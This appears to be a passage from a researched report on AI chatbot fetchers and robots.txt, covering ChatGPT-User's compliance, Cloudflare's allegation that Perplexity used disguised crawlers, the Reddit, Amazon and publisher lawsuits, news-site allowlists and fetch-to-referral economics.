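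TollBit reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT-User had visited disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt. This fits either reading, because on the other sites the bot may have obeyed the rule, or nobody may have asked a question that led it to a disallowed page. It reached disallowed pages on more sites than any other bot, but Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* (2026) points out that more sites disallow it than any other page fetcher.

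The result may not hold outside Europe. TollBit's sample had 3,906 publishers, of which 456 were European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* (2026). Bots ignored the rules of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of the median North American site.

OpenAI may have changed its documentation to match what the bot was already doing, since TollBit measured its 42% bypass rate mostly in the weeks before the change. Cloudflare's test is evidence against this, though it shows only how the bot behaved in that test.

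Site owners who look up ChatGPT-User may still find the old rule. Known Agents' *What is ChatGPT-User?* says the bot is expected to follow robots.txt, and that 15% of the top websites the company tracks have rules for it.

### What other companies say about their fetchers

| Company | Fetcher | Does it follow robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply" |
| Google | Google-Agent and others | Generally not |
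| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally not |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalFetcher | Not reliably |
| Microsoft | No separate robots.txt name for Copilot | Sites use tags inside the page instead |

Google has the longest list of exempt fetchers, many of which have nothing to do with chatbots. It added Google-Agent, which browses and performs tasks for users, on 20 March 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Perplexity's rule has almost the same wording as Google's: "Because a user requested the fetch, this fetcher generally ignores robots.txt rules" (quoted in *Perplexity-User*, by Can AI See It).

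Anthropic says all three of its declared bots follow robots.txt and don't try to get past CAPTCHAs. A site that disallows Claude-User stops Claude from fetching its pages to answer a question, though Claude may still read the copy in Brave's index. Anthropic makes this promise for those three bots and has a separate article about Claude-Agent, the name for browsers it hosts so that Claude can complete tasks for users.

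Microsoft's tags control how it may use a page, but not whether a program may open it. According to Layershift's *Which AI Bots Should You Allow on Your Website?*, a page with the NOARCHIVE tag stays out of Copilot's answers and Microsoft's AI training, while NOCACHE limits Copilot to the page's address, title and snippet. Pages with either tag still appear in Microsoft's search results.

These rules also don't cover fetchers that other companies build for AI assistants. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* describes a test of 21 such fetchers, only two of which requested robots.txt.

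### Is fetching a page for a user crawling?

Google defines a crawler as a program that automatically discovers and scans websites, and says that a fetcher typically makes a single request on behalf of a user. The case for the exemption depends mainly on this distinction. Browsers don't check robots.txt, and a program that opens one page for one person does much the same job as a browser. Fetching one article doesn't swamp a server or cast accidental votes, the two problems that led Koster to propose the file.

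*Managing exposure of Web content to AI systems*, a 2024 workshop paper, also treats robots.txt as covering crawlers but not user-triggered fetchers. But it takes these terms from Google, which has an interest in how the two are distinguished.

The exemption also covers tools that few people would call scrapers. Google's list includes Read Aloud, which fetches web pages and reads them aloud, and the program that creates link previews in Google Messages. If every program acting for a person had to obey robots.txt, a site that disallowed all bots would also shut out people who rely on Read Aloud because they have trouble reading a screen. Site owners would then be deciding what software their readers can use, which robots.txt has never let them do with browsers.

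Critics object that a chatbot often does more than open a page the user wanted. TollBit's *Google Just Told the Web What's Coming* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the best laptop deal and an agent that visits 50 review sites, which "starts to look a lot like crawling with extra steps". The user asked only for an answer, and the company's model chose which pages to open. The user never sees those sites or their advertising, and the company may keep the text, as Claude's fetch tool does.

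TollBit has a commercial interest in this argument, but Google's definition gives it some support. Google describes a fetcher as "typically" making a single request, which fits Google-Agent poorly because the agent has to load many pages to complete a task on a site.

### One request for five laptop reviews

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to compare five reviews of a laptop, and it opens one review on each of five sites. Each site's log gains a line like this invented one:

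```
203.0.113.7  2026-03-14T10:02:11Z  /reviews/laptop.html  200  48210  ChatGPT-User/1.0
```

The site's owner can tell from the line that a ChatGPT user's request probably led to the visit, but can't see the question, the other four sites or whether the answer linked to the review. If ChatGPT answers from a stored copy, there may be no line. There may also be several, since Serraris reported that some prompts bring two or all three of OpenAI's bots to a site.

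Figures from two companies give a rough idea of how many readers the five sites would get in return. Digiday reports that in TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, European publishers got one human visit from an AI app for every 179 visits by AI bots. On the sites in Known Agents' index, programs fetching pages for chatbot users make about 1.3% of all visits. Chatbots refer 0.1% of human visits, or 0.065% of all visits, so there are about 20 fetches for each referral.

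```
TollBit, Europe:    5 / 179 = 0.03 human visits, or one per 36 requests
Known Agents:       5 / 20  = 0.25 human visits, or one per 4 requests
```

TollBit's figure is probably too pessimistic for this purpose because it counts all AI bots, including training crawlers, which don't send readers to a site. Known Agents' figure is probably too optimistic because some referrals come from answers that needed no live fetch. The 0.1% is also rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 14 to 41 fetches per referral. By either figure, most of these requests would not bring a reader to any of the five sites.

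A person comparing the five reviews in a browser would make five visits and load the ads on each page. But many people would stop after one or two reviews, so the sites don't lose a human visit for every fetch.

On server load, the example favours the exemption, because one request for a page's text is less work for a server than a full browser visit. But the person didn't choose the five sites and will probably see none of them. If they had pasted five addresses into the chat, it would be much easier to argue that they had asked for those pages, even though the logs might look the same.

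Each site's logs also record only the visits to that site, so a publisher can't tell whether ChatGPT opened five pages for a user's request or 50, and only OpenAI could count the total.

By the usual definition, the laptop request isn't crawling, because the program didn't follow links on its own schedule. But that doesn't address the publishers' complaint. One request puts little load on a review site, but the site needs readers, and robots.txt has no rule that allows a program to fetch a page only if its user will see that page.

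According to PPC Land, Cloudflare has proposed a robots.txt signal that would let a site state what a bot may do with a page after fetching it, which is closer to what publishers care about. The strictest level lets the bot interact with the page but store nothing. The middle level lets it index the page, quote excerpts and link back, and the most permissive lets it summarise and reproduce the content. A comparison of five reviews would seem to need the most permissive level, regardless of who started the fetch. But like the rest of robots.txt, the signal can't force a bot to comply.

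### Agents that browse without a new request

The argument that a user asked for the page is weakest for agents such as OpenAI's dots, which keep working between conversations. Suppose a user tells an agent to watch the price of a laptop at five shops, and it checks every hour:

```
5 shops × 24 checks a day × 30 days = 3,600 visits a month
```

If a person asks an agent to check a price every hour, the agent revisits pages on a timer, as a crawler does. If an agent decides by itself to look something up, it visits the page without a specific instruction from anyone. OpenAI says that ChatGPT-User does not crawl the web "in an automatic fashion", so the company would have trouble applying that bot's exemption for user requests to hourly price checks.

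Google's list already includes programs that run when nobody is waiting for a page. One is Feedfetcher, which collects RSS and Atom feeds, the machine-readable lists of new articles that many sites publish. Google itself describes this as "crawling". The usual defence is that sites publish feeds for software to collect, but a shop doesn't publish its product pages for that purpose.

On 23 November 2026, Google also moved APIs-Google to its list of user-triggered fetchers. This client sends webhooks, which are automatic messages from one server to another. Google explained that these requests ignore robots.txt and come from the same IP addresses as its user-triggered fetchers. It therefore classified the client by its behavior rather than by whether a person had just requested something.

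There is little sign yet that such agents produce much traffic. Known Agents' August 2026 list of the 15 busiest types of bot didn't include AI agents that operate a browser, and the least busy type on the list made only 0.2% of bot visits. However, OpenAI didn't introduce dots until the following month, and agents in ordinary browsers are easy to miss.

### What it costs to block the fetcher

A site can refuse to serve ChatGPT-User. Fox recommends identifying user-triggered fetchers by name and returning a 403 error to them, either from the site's own server or through the company that delivers its pages.

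Cloudflare's customers can block the whole "Agent" category, which includes ChatGPT-User. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has blocked that category by default on pages with advertising, for sites that newly join its network. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page.

A robots.txt rule is the better way to block Claude-User. Anthropic warns that blocking its IP addresses may not be a lasting opt-out, because its bots then have trouble reading robots.txt. A site that wants to keep out both fetchers should use a server rule for ChatGPT-User and a robots.txt rule for Claude-User, and let both read the robots.txt file.

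The main drawback of a hard block is losing a place in some answers. Known Agents advises most sites against blocking ChatGPT-User because doing so can keep their pages out of chatbot answers and reduce visits from links. A site can limit this loss by refusing live fetches but still admitting OAI-SearchBot, though ChatGPT can then answer from the indexed copy.

Some sites disallow both bots in robots.txt. Search Engine Journal notes that these sites give up their place in ChatGPT's search answers but may still get visits from the fetcher.

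A study of news publishers suggests that blocking AI crawlers could reduce traffic by much more than the lost clicks. Researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School found that publishers who blocked the crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports. The drop also appeared in data on people's browsing, so fewer bot visits can't fully explain it.

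If chatbot referrals are anywhere near the 0.1% of human visits that Known Agents found, losing them can't explain a 7% drop. Blocking may also cost publishers the readers who see their name in an answer and visit later, or the publishers who chose to block may have been losing readers for other reasons. The study looked at robots.txt rules against AI crawlers, so a hard block on ChatGPT-User alone might have a very different effect.

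Shops have another reason to hesitate before blocking agents, which may have come to buy something. TollBit acknowledges that an agent completing a purchase might be worth more to a site than a human visit. On 17 November 2026, Google published a guide for sites that want to make sure Google-Agent can access them.

A hard block also works only on bots that the site can recognise. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven AI agents that operate real browsers, and Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of them. The paper's method caught all seven by analysing how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. A small site would find this method much harder to set up than a rule that blocks a bot by name.

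Sites can easily block ChatGPT-User because it identifies itself. Google is testing Web Bot Auth, a system of cryptographic signatures that lets a bot prove who runs it. But if sites use that proof mainly to block bots, companies will have a reason to send agents that look like ordinary browsers.

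## Perplexity: undeclared crawlers and the lawsuits over access

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of sending disguised crawlers to websites that had refused its declared bots. Perplexity denied this. Reddit, Amazon and several news publishers have sued Perplexity, each relying on a different area of law. Early rulings in these and related cases suggest that a site's terms of service and technical barriers matter more in US courts than its robots.txt file.

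### Cloudflare's test on unlisted websites

Some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still get their content after they had disallowed it in robots.txt and also blocked its two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare confirmed that the blocks were stopping those bots, then ran its own test.

Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that it had not made publicly discoverable. Each site's robots.txt file disallowed every bot, and server rules blocked Perplexity's declared bots. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about the domains, it described their contents in detail.

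Cloudflare reports that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, an undeclared one visited the site, identifying itself as Chrome on a Mac. The declared crawler was making 20 to 25 million requests a day, and Cloudflare attributed another 3 to 6 million a day to the undeclared one, across tens of thousands of domains. When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared crawler too, Perplexity answered from other sources, and its answers lacked details from the original pages.

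ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt in the same test. When Cloudflare replaced the robots.txt rule with a block page, ChatGPT-User also stopped, and no other visitor came in its place. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the undeclared crawler to a blocking rule available to all its customers, including those on free plans.

### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity spokesman Jesse Dwyer first called the accusation a "sales pitch" and said the bot "isn't even ours", according to CyberScoop's *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers*. He also said Cloudflare's screenshots showed that "no content was accessed".

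Perplexity answered more fully in *Agents or Bots?* (2025). It argued that fetching a page for a user isn't crawling, and said its assistant uses the page immediately and neither stores it nor trains on it. It also said that blocking such assistants would create a "two-tiered internet" where people's access depends on which tools infrastructure companies approve of.

Perplexity also said Cloudflare had blamed it for someone else's traffic. It attributed the 3 to 6 million daily requests to BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for its customers, and said its own use of BrowserBase came to fewer than 45,000 requests a day. As a share of the undeclared traffic, that is at most:

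```
45,000 / 6 million = 0.75%
45,000 / 3 million = 1.5%
```

If Perplexity is right, Cloudflare greatly overstated the volume. But the visits to the test sites could still have been among the remaining 1.5%, and Perplexity does not explain in its reply how it could describe pages on unlisted domains.

Perplexity's argument about user requests also doesn't answer the whole accusation. Even if a fetcher acting on a user's request doesn't have to follow robots.txt, the test sites had hard blocks as well. The owner had specifically refused Perplexity's software, although Perplexity could say that the sites would have admitted the same person in an ordinary browser.

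### What the test could and could not show

The basic finding is hard to dismiss because Cloudflare used new domains. If no search index ever held the pages, an old indexed copy can't explain the answers. In the experiment by Seiden and colleagues, by contrast, every site had admitted all bots for two months before closing to them.

The test is much weaker evidence of scheduled crawling. Cloudflare's staff asked about particular domains, so the visits to the test sites may all have been user-triggered fetches. Cloudflare also didn't publish its logs or say how many domains it used or how many questions it asked. Its estimate of millions of requests a day relies on machine learning and network signals that outsiders can't check.

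Seiden and colleagues found no sign of disguised visits by Perplexity in 2026, but their sites had no blocks in the first round, so Perplexity would have had no reason to disguise itself. The company may also have changed its methods by then. Cloudflare predicted in its post that the behaviour would "almost certainly change" once the post was public.

Cloudflare sells bot blocking, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the finding, and it used the post to tell readers that customers with an existing blocking rule were already protected. This doesn't make the test wrong, but an independent group could have repeated it cheaply, and a repeat would be more persuasive than either company's account.

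### Does robots.txt bind anyone in US law?

No US statute requires a bot to obey robots.txt, so a site owner who wants to sue must rely on a more general claim, and each kind of claim raises a different question.

| Claim | Main question for the court | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Did the company copy protected text, and does fair use excuse it? | News publishers against Perplexity |
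| Circumvention | Did it get past a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work? | Reddit against SerpApi and Perplexity |
| Breach of terms | Did it agree to the site's terms and then break them? | Reddit against Anthropic |
| Unauthorised computer access | Did it enter a computer system without permission? | Amazon against Perplexity |

Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET and PCMag, brought a circumvention claim against OpenAI under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), arguing that OpenAI had bypassed a technical protection by ignoring robots.txt. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed that claim, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

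The DMCA protects an access control only if people need to apply some information or process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password meets that description, but a robots.txt file doesn't because a bot can request a page without reading the file. Stein's decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't resolve Ziff Davis's separate claims that OpenAI infringed its copyrights.

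Robots.txt doesn't create a contract by itself, since a bot's operator can read it without agreeing to anything. A site's terms of service can require scrapers to follow the file, but the site then has to show that the scraper accepted those terms. Acceptance is easier to prove against someone who opened an account than against a visitor who never logged in.

A claim of unauthorised access is also difficult when anyone can open the page. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that scraping public profiles probably didn't break the federal hacking law. If a page can be opened without permission, a robots.txt rule is unlikely to make visiting it unauthorised.

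A robots.txt file can still matter as evidence. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada ruled against an author who knew how to keep Google from offering stored copies of his web pages and chose not to. The court treated that choice as implied permission. A company would have trouble arguing that it had implied permission from a site that had disallowed its bot by name. European Union law gives such opt-outs more weight than U.S. law does.

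### Reddit and the market for search results

In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity, SerpApi and other scraping companies in New York over posts taken from Google's search results. SerpApi sells what Masnick (2026) describes as an unauthorised API for search results, meaning a service through which a customer's program sends a query and receives the results as data. A chatbot company that buys this data can use a site's text without ever visiting the site:

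```
Reddit's server
  -> Googlebot
  -> Google's results page
  -> SerpApi
  -> chatbot company
  -> answer
```

Reddit's log shows only the visit from Googlebot. If Reddit disallowed Perplexity's bots in robots.txt or blocked them at the server, every step in the chain would still work. Reddit could keep its pages out of the chain only by giving up its place in Google's results.

Reddit says it planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity could reproduce its contents within hours. Seiden and colleagues later found Googlebot matches for Perplexity, which fit Reddit's account but would also fit a contract between Perplexity and Google.

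The trade also threatens Reddit's business of selling access to its users' posts. Reddit has a deal that gives Google access, but other companies have less reason to buy it if they can get the posts more cheaply from search results.

Reddit argues that the defendants circumvented the technical measures that protect Google's results from automated collection. Perplexity has responded that it doesn't train models on Reddit's content and that it summarises and cites public discussions. Masnick, who had already attacked the suit in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), objects that users own the copyright in their posts, that SerpApi scraped Google's site and not Reddit's, and that none of the defendants had signed the deal between Reddit and Google.

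Despite these objections, a federal judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss the case on 31 July 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) confirms that the claims against Perplexity and SerpApi can go ahead. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would make a valid claim.

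The suit was still active in November 2026, when Perplexity gave up trying to hire the law firm Proskauer Rose. Reddit had objected that the firm used to represent Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

Google did worse with a similar claim against SerpApi, which it sued in December 2025 for getting past its anti-scraping system. A judge in California dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because Google had not plausibly alleged that the system operated with the authority of the owners of the copyright in the results, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. Google can file an amended complaint.

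Reddit could face the same problem later, since it relies on Google's system to protect posts that its users own. So far, one trial court has allowed a circumvention claim over scraped search results and another has rejected one.

Reddit relied instead on its terms of service when it sued Anthropic. Anthropic argued that Reddit's claims were really about copyright and belonged in federal court. In September 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent all five claims back to a California state court. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement and cited 100,000 alleged visits by its bots. The state court still has to decide whether Anthropic is liable.

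A site like Reddit can bring a contract claim without owning the copyright in what its users write. But the claim works only against a company that accepted the site's terms, and a chatbot company that buys search results from someone else may never have accepted them.

### Amazon and the shopping agent

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about software that acts inside a customer's account. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon. Amazon tried to block the assistant by technical means, sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, and sued in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone.

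Amazon's main claim rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal hacking law. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. It also sued under a similar California law.

Perplexity replied that it had never accessed Amazon's computers. In a court filing quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), it wrote that "the only relevant access to Amazon’s servers was by users". Judge Maxine Chesney found the question close but sided with Amazon in March 2026 and issued an injunction barring the assistant from Amazon accounts.

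The Ninth Circuit threw out that injunction on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out in detail:

1. Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
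4. The assistant carries out the instructions in the user's browser.

The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. They held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions doesn't amount to entering Amazon's system, rejecting Amazon's argument that servers directing each step inside password-protected pages were hardly passive. The assistant couldn't be the one that broke the law either, because "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

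Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can withdraw a company's permission to enter even if users have shared their passwords with the company. That decision had seemed to favour Amazon, but its rule applies to a company that itself accesses the platform. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges in Amazon's case considered who was accessing the platform, not whether Perplexity had permission.

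The judges also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the CFAA, a customer who used Comet might have helped commit a crime. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for civil suits, and courts usually resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused.

The decision offers limited protection. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their users visit. ChatGPT-User makes such connections, since its requests come from OpenAI's IP addresses. OpenAI would need a different defence, such as arguing that anyone may open a public page.

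Eric Goldman, who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, compares it with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). He says RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets, and Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Amazon might likewise win on other grounds. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open claims outside the two hacking laws, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its user terms of service. Those terms could put the shopper in breach of contract, which Goldman sees as a risk for people who can't be expected to check every site's rules.

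Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the case went back to the trial court with no injunction in force.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The ruling applies only to the facts then before the court, so the hacking claim would look much stronger if Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's.

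Amazon resumed blocking on 20 September, when it began refusing Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin quotes a popup in which Amazon tells shoppers that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, a complaint it also made about Comet.

### News publishers and the difference between answers and training

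Publishers can bring a copyright claim over what a company does with an article, even if the company's bot was allowed to open the page. Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in New York in October 2024. They accuse it of copying their articles into its index and giving users answers that repeat or closely paraphrase them. They also object to invented passages that Perplexity attributed to their newspapers.

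Perplexity argues in its defence that nobody owns the facts in a news story. In August 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the suit or move it to California. The *New York Times* also sued Perplexity that December.

A related case has gone further on summaries. Publishers including Condé Nast and *The Atlantic* sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, over answers built from their articles. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss their claim that some of Cohere's summaries were close enough to the originals to infringe copyright, but she did not decide whether they did.

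These suits raise different questions from the ones about training. Suppose a newspaper publishes a 900-word investigation. If an AI company trains a model on it, the article is one of a vast number of texts that each adjust the model slightly, and most users will never see anything recognisable from it. But when a chatbot retrieves it to answer a question about the investigation, the user may get a 200-word summary and no longer need to read the article.

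That difference matters for fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other factors, whether the copy harms the market for the original. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their work. A court could accept that reasoning and still find that a detailed summary of today's news competes with the article.

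Retrieval can help a publisher in ways that training can't, because the answer can name and link to the source. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so a short answer that reports one fact in new words may copy nothing the publisher owns.

Courts will also have to decide who makes the copy. Goldman points to the *Cablevision* case, in which a company stored television recordings for its customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. A chatbot company could similarly argue that the user makes the copy when they paste in an article's address and ask for a summary. The argument is weaker if the user only asked a question and the model chose the article, and weaker still for an index that the company built before anyone asked.

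## Dow Jones and the publishers that now refuse bots by default

In May 2026, Dow Jones began refusing every bot on its news sites except those it names, instead of listing the ones it wanted to keep out. The policy covers all its free and paid consumer sites, including the *Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and *MarketWatch*, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). The *Journal*'s allowlist has more than 60 entries, including search engine crawlers and three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp.

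### An allowlist in robots.txt

Under its old policy, Dow Jones had to learn a bot's name before it could refuse it. An allowlist reverses that, as in this invented file:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: Bingbot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

Every bot except the first three should stay out, even one that starts crawling tomorrow under a name nobody has seen before.

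Nolly Evans, Dow Jones's chief development officer, told Nieman Lab that bots used to help people discover articles, but many now feed systems that summarise the articles or otherwise benefit from them "without a relationship in place". With the new file, Dow Jones means to tell those companies that they must negotiate. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, said on CNBC that AI companies can pay for journalism, "or we'll sue you".

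Bots that ignored the old file can ignore the new one too, and chatbot companies may still get the text through the search engines on the allowlist. But a company that scrapes the *Journal* can now hardly claim that the publisher implied permission by not naming its bot.

### How far the refusals have spread

Site owners began refusing AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited the websites behind widely used training datasets and found a rapid rise in AI-specific restrictions within one year, according to *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026). *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) traced robots.txt files back to January 2023 and found that refusals of GPTBot rose after OpenAI announced it that summer. Refusals of Googlebot stayed level, so site owners were not turning against bots in general.

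By September 2026, 12.7% of 11,100 popular sites disallowed at least one AI bot by name, according to Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*. Another 27.2% disallowed all bots with an asterisk rule. Some of those asterisk rules may be older than ChatGPT, and a robots.txt file doesn't record why its owner wrote it.

News publishers are much more likely to refuse AI bots by name than to refuse all bots by default. Zyte found that 64% of newspaper sites disallow at least one AI bot. Deck reports that Known Agents examined 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites and found that about 2%, or roughly 20 sites, refuse all bots by default. Many of these belong to News Corp, including *The Times* and *The Sun* in Britain and *The Australian*.

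Most publishers that name AI bots treat training bots and search bots differently. In Zyte's survey, sites that disallow GPTBot outnumber those that explicitly allow it by five to one, compared with two to one for OAI-SearchBot. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* likewise describes large publishers as balancing the need to protect their content against the wish to be found.

Reuters and *Time* adopted allowlists in the same month as Dow Jones. According to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, *Time* admits about 70 bots, some of which run parts of its own website. Reuters asks whether a bot offers a "fair value exchange", which can mean bringing in licence fees, sending readers, keeping the site working or supporting its advertising.

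People Inc., a large American magazine publisher, uses a hard block. When it switched to an allowlist at the start of 2026, the number of user-agent strings it blocked went from about 2,100 to more than 30,000, which suggests that a blocklist misses most of them. The amount of traffic it turned away may have grown less sharply, because many of those strings may belong to bots that rarely visit, and an operator can invent as many strings as it likes.

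Lindsay Van Kirk, who leads innovation at People Inc., accepts that some scrapers still get through. She wants to make scraping less profitable, for example by forcing scrapers to pay for home internet connections to disguise themselves. The block also stopped some useful programs. People Inc.'s email syndication broke for about five minutes because the company had forgotten to allow the software that checks links before publication.

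### Pages taken and readers sent

Search engines copy publishers' pages too, but publishers accepted this because search results sent them readers, who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. A chatbot can use the same page to answer a question without sending anyone to the site. Cloudflare compares what AI companies and search engines take with what they send back:

```
fetch-to-referral ratio = pages a company's bots request / visits that its services refer
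```

SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), from a marketing software company, compiles Cloudflare's ratios for each month. These are the numbers of pages fetched for each referral:

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 22 | 29,943 | No referrals counted |

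Suppose each company's bots fetched 100,000 pages from a newspaper in October, and each visitor earned the newspaper two cents in advertising. At these ratios, it would get:

```
Google:       100,000 / 3.8    = 26,316 visits    $526
Anthropic:    100,000 / 484    =    207 visits      $4
OpenAI:       100,000 / 782    =    128 visits      $3
Perplexity:   100,000 / 4,049  =     25 visits      $0.50
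```

OpenAI's figure for October is misleading. Cloudflare identifies referrals by the Referer header, a browser field that shows which site a visitor came from, and in October visits from ChatGPT's links largely stopped carrying it. SEOmator detected this on its own site because ChatGPT also adds a tag to the addresses it links to. The header was present on 298 of 596 tagged visits in two weeks of mid-September, but on only one of 405 in the last six days of SEOmator's October data.

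Even before that change, the ratio may have been too high. If half of ChatGPT's visits lacked the header everywhere, as they did on SEOmator's site, September's ratio of 340 should have been about 170. Visits from Claude's mobile app don't carry the header either, so PPC Land's *Crawl-to-referral ratio* treats the published figures as upper limits.

SEOmator attributes Anthropic's improvement to Claude sending more readers, but that can explain only part of it. Claude's share of all referrals rose by a third between August and October, from 0.30% to 0.40%. If total referrals stayed level, that increase would have lowered Anthropic's ratio from 909 to about 680. The ratio fell to 484, so Anthropic's bots probably also fetched fewer pages.

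The ratio combines all of each company's bots, which makes those that crawl heavily for training look worse. It also leaves out how many answers a chatbot builds from each stored page.

Google's ratio barely changed in 2026, but publishers could still be getting fewer readers from Google, because the ratio would stay the same if Google sent half as many readers and fetched half as many pages. According to 陳 (2026), in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*, the Pew Research Center found that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of cases when Google showed an AI Overview, its AI-written summary, and in 15% when it didn't. Only 1% clicked a source cited in the summary.

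### Licences and payment per fetch

*Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that publishers and AI companies have signed more than 50 agreements since 2023, but gives no sums. Deck puts News Corp's deal with OpenAI at more than $250 million. News Corp is the parent company of the *Wall Street Journal*, so that figure doesn't show what OpenAI pays for the *Journal* alone.

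Reuters has licensing deals with Microsoft and Meta. Alphonse Hardel, who runs its licensing business, told Digiday that blocking bots had helped bring companies into negotiations. However, Reuters already sold its news to other companies, so its experience may not apply to a publisher that depends on advertising.

Weiss and colleagues consider licences "unlikely to fully replace lost referral, advertising, and affiliate revenue". Cloudflare, however, profits from selling publishers the tools to control access.

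In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Crawl, which lets site owners charge crawlers for each fetch. The server answers a crawler with status code 402, "Payment Required", and sends the page only if the crawler's operator pays. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*, a site owner can let each crawler in for free, charge it or block it.

The newspaper in the example above earned $526 from Google's visits and $4 from Anthropic's for the same number of fetches. To make up the difference, it would have to charge Anthropic:

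```
($526 − $4) / 100,000 = $0.0052, or about half a cent per page
```

That price would work badly for an index, because a newspaper would earn half a cent for a single fetch even if a chatbot used the copy in 1,000 answers. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that Cloudflare gave this as its reason for moving to payment by use in July 2026. PPC Land describes the new payments as tied to citations. This brings payment closer to the value of the article, but a publisher can't count answers in its own log as it can fetches.

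No public figure shows how much publishers have earned from either system. Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* reports that the money available for such payments is still small compared with what publishers earn from search.

### What happened to traffic after publishers blocked AI bots

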